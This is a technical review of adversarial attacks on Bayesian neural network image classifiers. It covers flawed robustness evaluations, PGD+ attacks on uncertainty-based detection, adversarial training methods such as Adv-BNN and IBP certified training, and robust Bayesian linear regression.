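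Top-k's near-perfect scores are little evidence of how well it would detect attacks by someone who knows about the detector, because PGD was set up to change the label, not to keep the entropy normal. Tramèr and colleagues show that an attacker can easily do both, using a different detector that looks for unusual logits. Its developers had claimed that it detected 71.4% of attacked pictures. Tramèr and colleagues altered the attacked picture until its logits matched those of an ordinary picture from another class. Detection fell to 17%, and to zero once the attack also averaged over the detector's random noise. Matching logits also matches the predictive entropy, so the same approach is an obvious test for Top-k.

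### Versions of the study and its conclusions

A workshop paper in 2020 compared Bayesian and standard networks on OOD detection, and the longer paper of the same year added the defence experiments. The last version of this work is a chapter in the doctoral thesis of Mitros (2022), *Bayesian Neural Networks for Out of Distribution Detection*.

The group's claims about Bayesian networks vary in strength. In the abstract of the longer paper, Mitros and colleagues write that Bayesian models "on certain occasions marginally outperform" conventional ones. In the introduction, they say that some of these methods do outperform simpler networks, and this more confident wording also appears in the thesis.

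The measurements support the claim for some methods. SWAG and dropout sampling each had a higher AUROC than the standard network on eleven of twelve pairs of familiar and unfamiliar datasets. SWAG's gains were only one to three points when SVHN was the familiar dataset, but reached nearly thirteen when CIFAR-100 was. The joint energy model, which models the images as well as their labels, did worse than the standard network on nine pairs.

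The thesis chapter repeats the same accuracies, abstention rates and AUROCs for the defences, including the ones that add up to more than 100%, and reports no stronger attack. It adds the undefended networks to the table of OOD results, which makes the damage from smoothing easier to see, and Mitros states there that smoothing worsens detection.

He nevertheless lists the finding that defences improve OOD detection in Bayesian networks among the main contributions of the thesis. His table mostly contradicts this. It covers two Bayesian networks, three defences and three unfamiliar datasets, which gives 18 comparisons with an undefended network. The defence lowered the AUROC in 13 of them. Three of the five gains came from MMLDA with dropout sampling. The other two came from Top-k with dropout sampling and were smaller than 0.6 points.

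## Attacks on Bayesian networks that were not trained to resist them

The undefended Bayesian networks in the Dublin study classified fewer than 2% of attacked pictures correctly. Two earlier papers had given reasons to expect better. In *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) argued that averaging over weights cancels the gradients an attacker needs. In *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, Smith and Gal (2018) argued that a Bayesian network's uncertainty should rise on attacked inputs, which would let a system reject them.

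A small example shows how averaging sampled networks could resist an attack and how their disagreement could reveal it. Suppose one pixel is black in every training picture, as the corner pixels of handwritten digits usually are. The data then don't determine how a network should respond if that pixel brightens. There are two labels, and two sampled networks each give the correct one a logit 2 higher than the wrong one, which is a probability of 88%. When an attacker brightens the pixel, this difference rises by 5 in one network and falls by 5 in the other, so their probabilities become 99.9% and 4.7%. The attack would fool the second network on its own, but the average probability is 52%, which still favours the correct label. The two networks also disagree sharply, which a detector could use to flag the attack.

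### The argument from cancelling gradients

Carbone and colleagues extended this idea to large networks with unlimited training data. They considered the data manifold, the set of all pictures that the source of the data can produce, and argued that for pictures on it

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p(\theta \mid D)}\left[\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right] = 0$$

The argument has three steps:

1. In this limit, every sampled network has zero loss on every natural picture. Moving from one natural picture to a neighbouring one leaves the loss unchanged, so any gradient must point away from the manifold.
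2. For every network with gradient $v$ at a given picture, there is another that agrees with it on all natural pictures and has gradient $-v$.
3. If the prior favours neither network, both have the same posterior weight, and their gradients cancel.

The existence of an opposite network does not guarantee that the weights balance over the whole posterior. Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, describe the cancellation in the earlier paper as a conjecture and prove it for infinitely wide networks. Such a network behaves like a Gaussian process, whose average prediction is a weighted sum of similarities between the input and the training pictures. If the similarity depends on the dot product $x \cdot x_i$, a step at right angles to every training picture $x_i$ does not change the similarity.

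The proof by Bortolussi and colleagues requires the data manifold to be a linear subspace, so that any mixture of natural pictures is also a natural picture. Images of digits do not meet this condition, because an equal blend of a three and an eight is not a digit. The researchers expect the result to hold approximately on curved manifolds. They also stress that the gradients vanish only on average, and that individual sampled networks can remain easy to attack.

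In practice, a network is trained on finite data and has only an approximate posterior, so its average gradient is small rather than zero. Carbone and colleagues recognised that a small gradient might not stop FGSM, which uses only the gradient's sign and ignores its size. They tested FGSM on MNIST and FashionMNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, changing each pixel by at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

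On MNIST, a network trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) had 96.0% accuracy under FGSM and 97.0% under PGD, but 85.0% under random changes of the same size. Random changes reduced accuracy more than PGD did in three of the four combinations of dataset and inference method. Carbone and colleagues took this as confirmation that the gradients had vanished, but attacks that do less harm than random noise could also be a sign that the attacks themselves were faulty.

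### Uncertainty as an alarm

Smith and Gal hypothesised that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold, where the training data do not determine how the networks behave. Model uncertainty, measured by mutual information, should therefore be high for these examples. Predictive entropy is also high for ambiguous natural images, such as a digit that could be a one or a seven, so they expected it to raise more false alarms than mutual information.

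One experiment used photographs of cats and dogs and an ImageNet network with dropout in its retrained final layers. The task was to separate attacked photographs from a mixture of clean ones and ones with random noise. Under two iterative attacks with a perturbation limit of 5/255, mutual information gave AUROCs of 73% and 66%. Predictive entropy gave AUROCs of only 7% and 5%, because the network's predictions were usually more certain for attacked photographs than for the others.

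Smith and Gal identified a weakness in their own approach. Mutual information can never exceed predictive entropy, so an attack that makes the averaged prediction confident also removes the disagreement that mutual information measures. An ordinary attack already tends to do this, because pushing an image deep into a wrong class lowers the entropy.

They did not present dropout as a convincing defence. On MNIST, they found regions far from any training picture where the network confidently labelled meaningless images, and they blamed the crudeness of the approximation. They nevertheless wrote that dropout networks are harder to attack than ordinary ones, but the results in their table suggest the opposite. The iterative attacks changed the label in 90% to 92% of cases with dropout sampling and 74% to 76% without it.

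Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018) gave an early warning about such detectors in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*. They used a Gaussian process classifier as a smoother substitute for a Bayesian network and found that its confidence and uncertainty could both look normal when its answer was wrong.

### Faults in the tests

Feng and colleagues examined the published code behind these claims. They found several faults that had weakened the attacks or flattered the detectors.

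The most common mistake was applying the softmax twice. A Bayesian network averages probabilities, so its output has already passed through a softmax, but standard attack software is designed for logits and applies another. If the network gives one of ten classes a probability of 100%, the extra softmax turns this into $e/(e+9)$, or 23%. The loss then ranges only from 1.46, when the network is certain of the right label, to 2.46, when it is certain of a wrong one, which gives the attack a much weaker signal.

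Carbone and colleagues had also averaged the gradients of the individual networks' losses. The correct attack uses the gradient of the loss of the average prediction:

$$\nabla_x L\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p(\cdot \mid x,\theta)],\, y\big) \quad \text{instead of} \quad \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\nabla_x L(p(\cdot \mid x,\theta),\, y)\big]$$

Suppose one sampled network gives the correct label a probability of 90% and another, already fooled, gives it 1%. To lower the average, the attacker has to lower the probability from the network that is still right. The slope of the loss with respect to the correct label's logit is 0.10 in size for that network and 0.99 for the fooled one, so if the attacker simply averages the slopes, the fooled network largely determines the direction of the attack. The loss of the average prediction instead weights each slope by the network's share of the total probability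 given to the correct label. The effective slopes are then 0.099 for the network that is still right and 0.011 for the fooled one.

The two gradients are the same in the infinite-data limit, where all the sampled networks agree on natural images. They can differ considerably in a finite network, so the theory gives little assurance about attacks on real networks.

Numerical overflow was a further problem. The networks produced such large logits that the computed gradient was exactly zero for many pictures, which left the attacker with no direction to follow. Feng and colleagues divided the logits by 100 while constructing the attacks, then tested the attacked pictures on the original networks. These are the accuracies on MNIST, in per cent:

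| Inference method | Attack | Reported | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | FGSM | 96.0 | 11.62 |
| HMC | PGD | 97.0 | 2.19 |
| Variational | FGSM | 93.6 | 51.45 |
| Variational | PGD | 93.8 | 0.07 |

The drop from 97.0% to 2.19% reflects a stronger attack as well as the corrections. The original test used a perturbation limit of 0.1 and 15 steps of PGD, while the new one used 0.3 and 40 steps. FashionMNIST allows a fairer comparison because both groups used a limit of 0.1. Carbone and colleagues reported 82.6% for HMC under PGD, while Feng and colleagues found 6.73% for their own HMC network. The networks' different designs are unlikely to explain a gap of 76 points.

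Another re-test kept the limit on pixel changes fixed but corrected the attack code that Jiaru Zhang and co-workers had used on their 2021 regularised Bayesian network. Their code computed each gradient from a single randomly drawn network, and its PGD steps were thousands of times larger than the permitted change, so pixels could only jump between the ends of the allowed range. At a limit of 0.16, the corrections reduced the measured accuracy from 11.4% to 4.2% under PGD and from 44.2% to 24.0% under FGSM.

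The cats-and-dogs experiment had different faults, besides a double softmax. The code left batch normalisation in training mode, so the network rescaled its internal signals using statistics from the current batch. Clean, noisy and attacked photographs were in separate batches, so these statistics could reveal which group a photograph belonged to. The code also clipped the noisy photographs' pixel values, which ran from 0 to 255, to between 0 and 1. This erased most of their content and made them look alike, and the network was very certain about them. Because noisy photographs counted as harmless, their low uncertainty made the detector look better.

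After the corrections, rejecting the most uncertain photographs no longer raised accuracy on the rest, and mutual information was no better than total entropy. Feng and colleagues report selective accuracy rather than AUROC, so there is no corrected figure to compare directly with the 73%.

### Clean and attacked accuracy

Feng and colleagues then trained Bayesian networks with four inference methods: HMC, dropout sampling, standard variational inference, and function-space variational inference, which fits a distribution over the functions a network can compute. They regarded the function-space method as the state of the art. They used MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, with l-infinity limits of 0.3, 0.1 and 8/255 respectively. Each attack step averaged the predictions of 10 sampled networks, and the final prediction averaged 100.

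The table shows some of their results, in per cent. The MNIST and FashionMNIST networks have four layers, and the CIFAR-10 networks have 18.

| Data | Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | HMC | 99.26 | 21.44 | 0.57 |
| MNIST | Function-space | 99.27 | 41.94 | 0.60 |
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.34 | 37.18 | 1.10 |
| FashionMNIST | HMC | 92.33 | 32.79 | 6.73 |
| FashionMNIST | Function-space | 92.58 | 23.93 | 5.45 |
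| FashionMNIST | Ordinary | 92.27 | 34.73 | 8.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | Dropout | 94.12 | 26.45 | 4.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | Function-space | 93.48 | 43.85 | 5.18 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 93.46 | 23.95 | 4.74 |

Bayesian averaging hardly affected clean accuracy and gave no useful protection against PGD. The few per cent accuracy that remained under attack is not evidence of robustness, because the ordinary networks kept about as much. Feng and colleagues think a better-tuned attack could bring accuracy close to zero.

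On CIFAR-10, function-space inference seems 20 points more robust than an ordinary network under FGSM, but the difference is less than half a point under PGD. *Bayesian Low-Rank LeArning (Bella)* (2024), which appeared after this study, still used FGSM to support its claim that a new Bayesian method is more robust on CIFAR-10.

Feng and colleagues also tested smaller perturbation limits, because large ones might hide a modest Bayesian advantage. Robust accuracy at the smaller limits varied widely with the random seed and training settings, and they did not find Bayesian networks markedly more robust.

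They accept the infinite-data theory as correct, but object that it does not explain the reported experiments, which depended on faulty attacks. They also leave open whether HMC would protect networks larger than theirs, which had only about 100,000 weights. Some details are also in doubt, since their main table gives HMC's clean MNIST accuracy as 99.26%, while their description of the training gives it as about 96%.

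None of the networks in these experiments were adversarially trained. Feng and colleagues review earlier attempts to combine adversarial training with Bayesian inference but do not test the combination, so their results apply only to the claim that Bayesian networks are robust without such training.

### PGD+ and the detection of attacked pictures

Feng and colleagues developed a two-stage attack, PGD+, to test whether uncertainty can expose adversarial examples. The first 40 steps alter the picture to move the network's prediction away from the label it originally gave. The next 40 steps start from that result and lower the predictive entropy, while keeping the picture within the original perturbation limit. Neither stage requires the true label.

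Half the test images were clean and half were attacked. The score was selective accuracy averaged over all rejection rates, and random rejection scores about 50%. On CIFAR-10, the three methods tested scored between 19.7% and 20.1% under PGD+. Plain PGD was nearly as damaging, even though it targets only the label, and the methods scored between 19.8% and 22.9% under it. This fits Smith and Gal's observation that pushing an image into a wrong class also lowers its predictive entropy.

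PGD+ made a bigger difference on MNIST, where function-space inference scored 38.8% under PGD and 17.5% under PGD+. HMC still scored 60.2% under PGD+, so rejecting uncertain images was better than rejecting at random. Feng and colleagues write that all the methods fail and score close to the minimum, which overstates HMC's failure on MNIST. HMC scored 41.3% on FashionMNIST.

### Making unfamiliar pictures look certain

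OOD detection is one of the main reasons to use a Bayesian network, and Feng and colleagues knew of no earlier attacks on it. They paired MNIST with FashionMNIST in both directions, and CIFAR-10 with SVHN. Half of each test set came from the unfamiliar dataset. The attacker altered only the unfamiliar images, using the gradient to lower the network's predictive entropy on them.

The score is again average selective accuracy, which runs from about 15% for complete failure to about 85% for perfect detection.

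| Familiar data | Inference method | No attack | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | HMC | 83.92 | 61.02 | 47.16 |
| MNIST | Dropout | 83.88 | 55.22 | 20.01 |
| MNIST | Variational | 83.92 | 48.21 | 18.03 |
| MNIST | Function-space | 84.10 | 60.00 | 15.45 |
| FashionMNIST | HMC | 77.57 | 61.90 | 45.14 |
| FashionMNIST | Function-space | 76.75 | 28.94 | 15.15 |
| CIFAR-10 | Dropout | 77.51 | 75.31 | 15.31 |
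| CIFAR-10 | Variational | 79.16 | 72.97 | 15.33 |
| CIFAR-10 | Function-space | 80.54 | 78.15 | 15.24 |

With MNIST as the familiar data, the detection score for function-space inference fell from 84.10%, which is almost perfect detection, to 15.45%, which is almost complete failure. The network became more certain about nearly all the altered clothing pictures than about real digits, so a system that rejects uncertain inputs would reject the digits and accept the clothing. All three methods tested on CIFAR-10 failed just as completely under PGD, although FGSM had lowered their scores by only two to six points.

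HMC was the most resistant method, which suggests that a better approximation of the posterior makes uncertainty harder to manipulate, but its score on MNIST still fell from 83.92% to 47.16%, slightly below random rejection. Its advantage might shrink under a stronger attack. Each attack step used 10 sampled networks, while the prediction averaged 100. If networks sampled by HMC disagree more than those from the other methods, 10 of them approximate that average less accurately. Feng and colleagues saw no need for more samples because 10 were enough to defeat every method.

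The detection tests show that Bayesian uncertainty fails under attack. They include no ordinary network for comparison, so they don't show whether it fails more or less badly than a single network's entropy.

### Follow-ups

Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, accept that Bayesian methods do not guarantee robustness and describe PGD+ as a heuristic. They replace its two stages with a single objective. The attacker chooses a target distribution $\pi_A$ over the labels and looks for the permitted input $x'$ whose prediction comes closest to it:

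$$\min_{x'} \; \text{KL}\big(\pi_A(y)\,\|\,p(y \mid x', D)\big)$$

The attacker can make an unfamiliar picture look familiar by choosing a target that gives one label nearly all the probability, or make a familiar picture look unfamiliar by choosing a target that gives every label equal probability. The method also works for Bayesian models that predict a number instead of a class.

The gradient of this objective contains a ratio of two averages over the posterior. Estimating both averages from a few sampled networks gives a biased ratio, even if each estimate is unbiased. Arce and colleagues remove this bias by randomly varying the number of samples and adding weighted correction terms. They report that small changes made using this gradient estimate undermine OOD detection for a network trained on MNIST, with pictures of letters as the unfamiliar data.

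Researchers have also begun to use PGD+ to test defended networks, for example in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025). But some still present higher uncertainty on attacked inputs as a safeguard without attacking the uncertainty itself. *AEGIS* (2026) reports higher entropy on attacked images for an evidential classifier, which predicts a distribution over class probabilities but is not a Bayesian network. Its tests include FGSM, PGD and patches placed on the image, but it describes none of them as designed to keep the entropy low.

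## Adversarial training of Bayesian networks

Bayesian averaging might improve adversarial training, although it does not stop an attacker by itself. Adversarially trained networks resist attacks much better on their training images than on new ones, and averaging many networks often reduces this kind of overfitting. Combining the two methods might also give more useful uncertainty estimates than a single robust network.

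### The robust objective

Variational inference looks for the distribution $q$ over the weights that maximises

$$\sum_i \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim q}\left[\log p(y_i \mid x_i, \theta)\right] - \text{KL}\big(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\big)$$

The sum rewards weights that explain the training data, and the KL term penalises distance from the prior $p(\theta)$. Liu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adv-BNN*, combined this with adversarial training by replacing each picture's likelihood with its lowest value in the permitted range $S$:

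$$\max_q \; \sum_i \min_{\delta_i \in S} \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim q}\left[\log p(y_i \mid x_i + \delta_i, \theta)\right] - \text{KL}\big(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\big)$$

In Adv-BNN, every weight has its own Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the prior is a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation $s_0$. The KL term for one weight is then

$$\log\frac{s_0}{\sigma} + \frac{\sigma^2 + \mu^2}{2s_0^2} - \frac{1}{2}$$

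This term is zero when the weight's distribution equals the prior. It grows when the mean moves away from zero, which discourages large weights, and when $\sigma$ becomes very small, which keeps the weights random. Random weights tend to raise the average loss, so without this term training would usually shrink every $\sigma$ towards zero and produce an ordinary adversarially trained network.

Liu and colleagues found the KL term too strong for small datasets and large networks, so they multiplied it by a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. A factor of 0.1, for example, has the same effect as counting every training image ten times. This makes the fitted distribution narrower than the data justify, so its spread understates the uncertainty.

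### Adv-BNN

For each batch, the method runs PGD against networks sampled from the current weight distribution, then updates the means and standard deviations of the weights using the resulting adversarial images. This doubles the number of parameters to learn, but Liu and colleagues report that total training time increases little. Averaging the predictions of 10 to 20 sampled networks was enough.

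They expected the randomness to help because adversarial training keeps the loss from changing sharply around the training pictures, while around CIFAR-10 test pictures it can still change sharply. They compared Adv-BNN with ordinary adversarial training on the same network designs, using CIFAR-10, STL-10 (a set of larger photographs with 5,000 for training) and a subset of ImageNet with 143 classes. The l-infinity limits were 0.035 and 0.07 for CIFAR-10 and STL-10, and 0.01 and 0.02 for the ImageNet subset. A limit of 0.035 is about 9/255. All figures are accuracies in per cent:

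| Data | Training | Clean | Smaller limit | Larger limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary adversarial | 80.3 | 31.1 | 10.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adv-BNN | 79.7 | 45.4 | 18.6 |
| STL-10 | Ordinary adversarial | 63.2 | 27.4 | 7.0 |
| STL-10 | Adv-BNN | 59.9 | 37.6 | 21.1 |
| ImageNet subset | Ordinary adversarial | 48.7 | 23.0 | 7.5 |
| ImageNet subset | Adv-BNN | 47.3 | 39.3 | 24.6 |

Adv-BNN, which combines a Bayesian network with adversarial training, lost 0.6 to 3.3 points of clean accuracy and gained 8 to 17 points under attack. A Bayesian network without adversarial training was no more robust than an undefended network, so any gain had to come from the combination. Liu and colleagues did not measure calibration or OOD detection.

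### Averaging the attacker's gradients

The attack in these tests drew one new set of weights at each PGD step and followed the gradient of that single network. Liu and colleagues argued that the noise from this sampling would cancel over many steps. But PGD uses only the sign of each gradient, so when the gradient is very noisy, most steps undo one another. If a pixel's gradient averages 0.1 across the sampled networks, with a standard deviation of 1, a single network gives the right sign 54% of the time, and 20 steps move the pixel an average of only 1.6 steps in the right direction. Averaging the gradients of 40 networks before taking the sign raises the 54% to 74% and the average progress to 9.5 steps.

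Liu and colleagues also increased the number of PGD steps to 1,000 and saw little change in accuracy. This is weak evidence of robustness, because the gradients are so noisy that nearly half of the extra steps move a given pixel back from the edge of its permitted range.

Zimmermann (2019), in *Comment on Adv-BNN*, repeated the STL-10 test with gradients averaged over several sets of weights. He also retuned the ordinary adversarially trained network to make it more robust, and trained a new Adv-BNN on attacks with averaged gradients. All attacks ran for 150 steps, and the Bayesian predictions averaged 40 networks. The ordinary network has no random weights, so plain PGD is the appropriate attack for it. Figures are in per cent:

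| STL-10 network | Clean | 0.035, plain PGD | 0.035, averaged | 0.07, plain PGD | 0.07, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial, retuned | 53.9 | 30.6 | – | 10.8 | – |
| Adv-BNN | 59.9 | 37.6 | 30.3 | 21.1 | 8.6 |
| Adv-BNN, trained on averaged attacks | 53.2 | 38.2 | 31.2 | 31.2 | 13.4 |

With averaged gradients, Adv-BNN loses its advantage at 0.035 and falls two points behind at 0.07. Training on the stronger attack puts it slightly ahead again, but Zimmermann says this difference may only reflect the choice of training settings.

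He compares only robustness, though, and the retuned ordinary network gained robustness but lost clean accuracy. Its clean accuracy was 53.9%, compared with 63.2% for the ordinary network of Liu and colleagues and 59.9% for Adv-BNN. At a limit of 0.035, Adv-BNN matches the retuned network's robust accuracy and has six points more clean accuracy. This could be a real, modest benefit of the Bayesian method, or the ordinary network could have reached the same balance with different settings.

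Adv-BNN may be even less robust than Zimmermann found. He averaged the gradients of the separate networks' losses, which Feng and colleagues consider a weaker attack than using the gradient of the averaged prediction's loss. He does not state how many networks he used for each gradient, and AutoAttack did not yet exist. Problems in the published code also kept him from testing CIFAR-10 and the ImageNet subset, so his results do not directly refute the 14-point gain reported for CIFAR-10. But that gain is doubtful because it was measured with the same single-network attack.

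### Training with certified bounds

Wicker, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness*, avoided reliance on any particular attack. They changed the likelihood itself, so that a set of weights counts as a good explanation of a picture only if it also classifies the altered versions correctly:

$$p_{\text{robust}}(y \mid x, \theta) = \lambda\, p(y \mid x, \theta) + (1-\lambda) \min_{\delta \in S} p(y \mid x + \delta, \theta)$$

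They set $\lambda$ to 0.25, which gives the worst case three times the weight of the clean image. Because the training method changes only the likelihood, it works with any posterior approximation. They tried it with HMC, SWAG and three forms of variational inference.

The attacker here can choose a different change for each sampled network, whereas Adv-BNN uses a single change chosen to harm the networks on average. The objective therefore allows for a stronger attacker, but the mixture limits the penalty for a successful attack. If a network is certain of the right label on the clean image and an attack reduces that probability to zero, the robust likelihood is still 0.25. The loss is then 1.39, while training on attacked images alone would give an infinite loss.

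Finding the exact minimum is intractable, so Wicker and colleagues compute a guaranteed lower bound with interval bound propagation (IBP), which tracks the range of possible values through the network layer by layer. Suppose a unit multiplies two inputs by 2 and −1 and adds the results, and the inputs can lie within 0.1 of 0.5 and 0.3. The middle of the output range is $2 \times 0.5 - 0.3 = 0.7$, and the output can differ from it by at most $2 \times 0.1 + 1 \times 0.1 = 0.3$, so the output lies between 0.4 and 1.0. After the last layer, IBP takes the lowest possible logit for the correct class and the highest for every other class. These extremes may never occur together, so the bound can be far below the true minimum, but no attack within the limit can push the value below the bound.

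The same calculation certifies the trained Bayesian network by bounding each sampled network's probabilities and averaging the bounds. If the correct label's probability is at least 80% under one network and at least 30% under another, the average is at least 55%, so the predicted label cannot change even if the second network misclassifies the input. This certificate applies to a fixed set of sampled networks. If a system draws new weights for every prediction, the certificate must also account for the variation between samples.

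The best certified accuracies were about 75% on MNIST and 73% on FashionMNIST, both at an l-infinity perturbation limit of 0.1, and 50% on CIFAR-10 at 1/255. The MNIST networks had one hidden layer of 512 units, and the CIFAR-10 networks had two convolutional layers and a clean accuracy of around 60%. On MNIST, networks trained with PGD instead of IBP resisted PGD attacks about 80% of the time, but their certified accuracy was zero. On CIFAR-10, IBP training roughly doubled the average certified radius, measured on 100 images.

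Wicker and colleagues call the CIFAR-10 result comparable to the best certified results for non-Bayesian networks at the time. In their main experiments they do not train a non-Bayesian network of the same design with IBP, so the results do not show whether the Bayesian part contributes to the certificate. The perturbation limit of 1/255 is an eighth of the usual 8/255, and the 60% clean accuracy is far below the 94.8% of an ordinary network on RobustBench.

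The accuracies under PGD depend on how good the attack is, unlike the certificates. Feng and colleagues found a double softmax and averaged gradients in the code, the same faults that had weakened other attacks on Bayesian networks. They report that these faults raised the measured accuracy of an HMC network on FashionMNIST from about 6% to 40%. Wicker and colleagues had warned that another attack might defeat the HMC networks that seemed to resist PGD, because those networks had no certificate.

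### Uncertainty after certified training

Wicker and colleagues also measured uncertainty on unaltered images. When the networks were trained on MNIST, IBP training made every type of Bayesian network more uncertain about FashionMNIST clothing, while the networks stayed confident about digits. On CIFAR-10, networks with standard training were more confident about SVHN house numbers than about CIFAR-10 images. IBP training reversed this for every method except SWAG.

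Wicker and colleagues describe these changes as better calibrated uncertainty, but they are referring to OOD detection. Their main results are plots of entropy, without an AUROC or an expected calibration error (ECE). IBP training also raised the entropy on CIFAR-10 pictures, which they think may be a sign of better calibration, since the networks were right only about 60% of the time. It could equally be a sign of underconfidence. Ledda and colleagues showed why training on attacked pictures lowers confidence too far, and the robust likelihood encourages the same underconfidence.

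The paper's entropy formula averages the entropies of the separate networks, so it measures only data uncertainty and leaves out disagreement between the networks. If the plots follow this formula, they do not show whether robust training preserves that disagreement, which is the part of uncertainty specific to Bayesian networks.

### Mode collapse and information gain

The posterior of a neural network usually has many peaks, or modes, because very different settings of the weights can explain the same data. Doan, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2022) argue in *Bayesian Learning with Information Gain Provably Bounds Risk* that adversarial training of a Bayesian network can lead to mode collapse, where the sampled networks all gather around one peak. These networks are similar, so averaging them adds little, and their disagreement is a poor measure of the model's epistemic uncertainty. Adv-BNN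 is especially prone to this problem because it uses a single Gaussian per weight, which can describe only one peak.

Doan and colleagues therefore first try to prevent the collapse, so that the samples represent several peaks. They then add an objective based on information gain, which measures how much the model learns from a training picture. Because a robust network should ignore the attacker's changes and use only the picture's informative content, the objective pushes the information gained from a clean picture and from its attacked version to be similar.

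They prove that minimising this objective brings the risk under attack close to the ordinary empirical risk. TRADES has a related aim, since it penalises differences between predictions on clean and attacked images. In both cases, a small gap on the training images helps only if it carries over to new ones.

*Bayesian Learning with Information Gain Provably Bounds Risk* reports up to 20% better robustness than adversarial training and Adv-BNN, under PGD with a limit of 0.035 on CIFAR-10 and STL-10. The 20% is the best case across both datasets and both rival methods. The Adv-BNN paper had reported a gain of 10 to 14 points over adversarial training at the same limit, but the STL-10 result did not hold under a stronger attack. Feng and colleagues call the observation about mode collapse interesting, but they did not re-test the information-gain method. Its reported gain remains provisional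 until someone attacks its averaged prediction with enough sampled networks.

Feng and colleagues' survey also includes a 2021 study by Uchendu and co-workers, who trained Bayesian networks directly on adversarial examples. Uchendu's team reported small improvements in robustness but released no code that would let others check the results.

### Is the result still a posterior?

Feng and colleagues object that none of these methods performs proper Bayesian inference. Variational inference approximates the posterior because maximising its objective is equivalent to minimising the distance between $q$ and $p(\theta \mid D)$. Adv-BNN and the method of Doan and colleagues break this equivalence by replacing the data with attacked images that depend on the current weights. Feng and colleagues raise a similar objection to the changed likelihood used by Wicker and colleagues.

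The robust likelihood of Wicker and colleagues does not sum to one over the labels, although they call it a well-defined probability. Suppose a network gives label A 70% and label B 30%, and an attacker can lower either by 20 points. The worst cases are 50% for A and 10% for B. With $\lambda = 0.25$, the robust likelihoods are 55% and 15%, which sum to only 70%. The attacker is allowed to know the correct label and lowers the probability of that label, so no single set of predictions corresponds to these numbers.

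This does not make the methods useless as defences. Generalised Bayesian inference allows any loss in place of the negative log-likelihood and gives a distribution over weights known as a Gibbs posterior:

$$q(\theta) \propto \exp\Big(-\sum_i \ell(\theta, x_i, y_i)\Big)\, p(\theta)$$

The objection matters more for uncertainty. If the model is right, the spread of an ordinary posterior reflects how uncertain the weights remain given the data. The spread of a robust Gibbs posterior also depends on the limit set on the attacker, so its calibration and OOD detection need to be tested separately.

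### A robust posterior for linear regression

Sabanayagam, Tsuchida and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression*, studied a robust Gibbs posterior in a case where they could calculate the worst attack exactly. The model predicts a number $y$ as $\theta^\top x$ plus Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$. An attacker who can change $x$ by an l2 length of up to $\delta$ does the most damage by moving it along the direction of $\theta$, which shifts the prediction by $\delta\|\theta\|$. The attacker picks whichever sign increases the error, so apart from a constant the loss is

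$$\ell_\delta(\theta, x, y) = \frac{\big(|y - \theta^\top x| + \delta\|\theta\|\big)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

With weights of length 1 and $\delta = 0.1$, the attacker increases a prediction error of 0.5 to 0.6, which raises the squared error from 0.25 to 0.36. Expanding the square gives a term $\delta^2\|\theta\|^2/2\sigma^2$ for every training example, and this term has the same form as the penalty from a Gaussian prior. The robust posterior therefore favours smaller weights, as a tighter prior would.

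They compared this posterior with the ordinary one on seven datasets, using HMC to draw the weights and $\delta = 0.1$ for both training and testing. The features were scaled to a standard deviation of 1. These are the results for four of the datasets, as negative log-likelihoods (NLL) averaged over five runs, where lower is better:

| Dataset | Clean, ordinary | Clean, robust | Attacked, ordinary | Attacked, robust |
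|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 1.1586 | 1.1729 | 1.2539 | 1.2178 |
| California Housing | 1.1193 | 1.1267 | 1.1910 | 1.1769 |
| Auto MPG | 1.0231 | 1.0228 | 1.0552 | 1.0469 |
| Wine Quality | 1.2339 | 1.2322 | 1.2696 | 1.2627 |

The robust posterior had a lower average NLL under attack on all seven datasets. On clean data, its NLL was lower for two datasets, Auto MPG and Wine Quality, and higher for the other five. Sabanayagam and colleagues suggest that robust Bayesian models may sometimes avoid the severe trade-off between robustness and accuracy seen elsewhere. The evidence is thin, since the two gains on clean data were 0.0003 and 0.0017, with standard deviations across runs of 0.006 to 0.008. Any real gain could come from favouring smaller weights alone, which helps when the original prior is too loose. The comparison also lacks an ordinary adversarially trained regression, so it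 does not isolate the effect of Bayesian averaging.

They also proved an upper bound on the loss for new data, using a general theorem of the following form:

$$\text{expected loss} \;\le\; \text{training loss} + \frac{\text{KL}(q\,\|\,p) + \log(1/\beta)}{n} + \psi$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples, and the bound holds with probability at least $1-\beta$. Both losses are averages over weights drawn from $q$ and can be measured under attack. $\psi$ reflects how variable the loss is and does not shrink as $n$ grows, so the bound stays conservative however much data there is. $\psi$ also depends on the length of the true weight vector, which Sabanayagam and colleagues knew for their synthetic data but is unknown for real data.

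These results do not carry over directly to deep networks. The exact formula for the worst attack requires a linear model. For a deep network, PGD may miss the worst change and IBP usually overestimates its effect, so the posterior is fitted to an attacker who is either too weak or too strong. HMC can accurately sample a handful of regression weights, but large networks need cruder approximations. Robust image classifiers also lose a lot of accuracy because they fail to generalise, which is much less of a problem for a regression with few features and many examples.

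### How little these studies measure

Feng and colleagues criticise earlier work on adversarially trained Bayesian networks for considering only accuracy. This is not entirely fair to Wicker and colleagues, who also plotted entropy on out-of-distribution (OOD) images. Sabanayagam and colleagues study regression, which has no direct equivalent of the OOD tests used for classifiers. They report negative log-likelihood but no separate measure of calibration.

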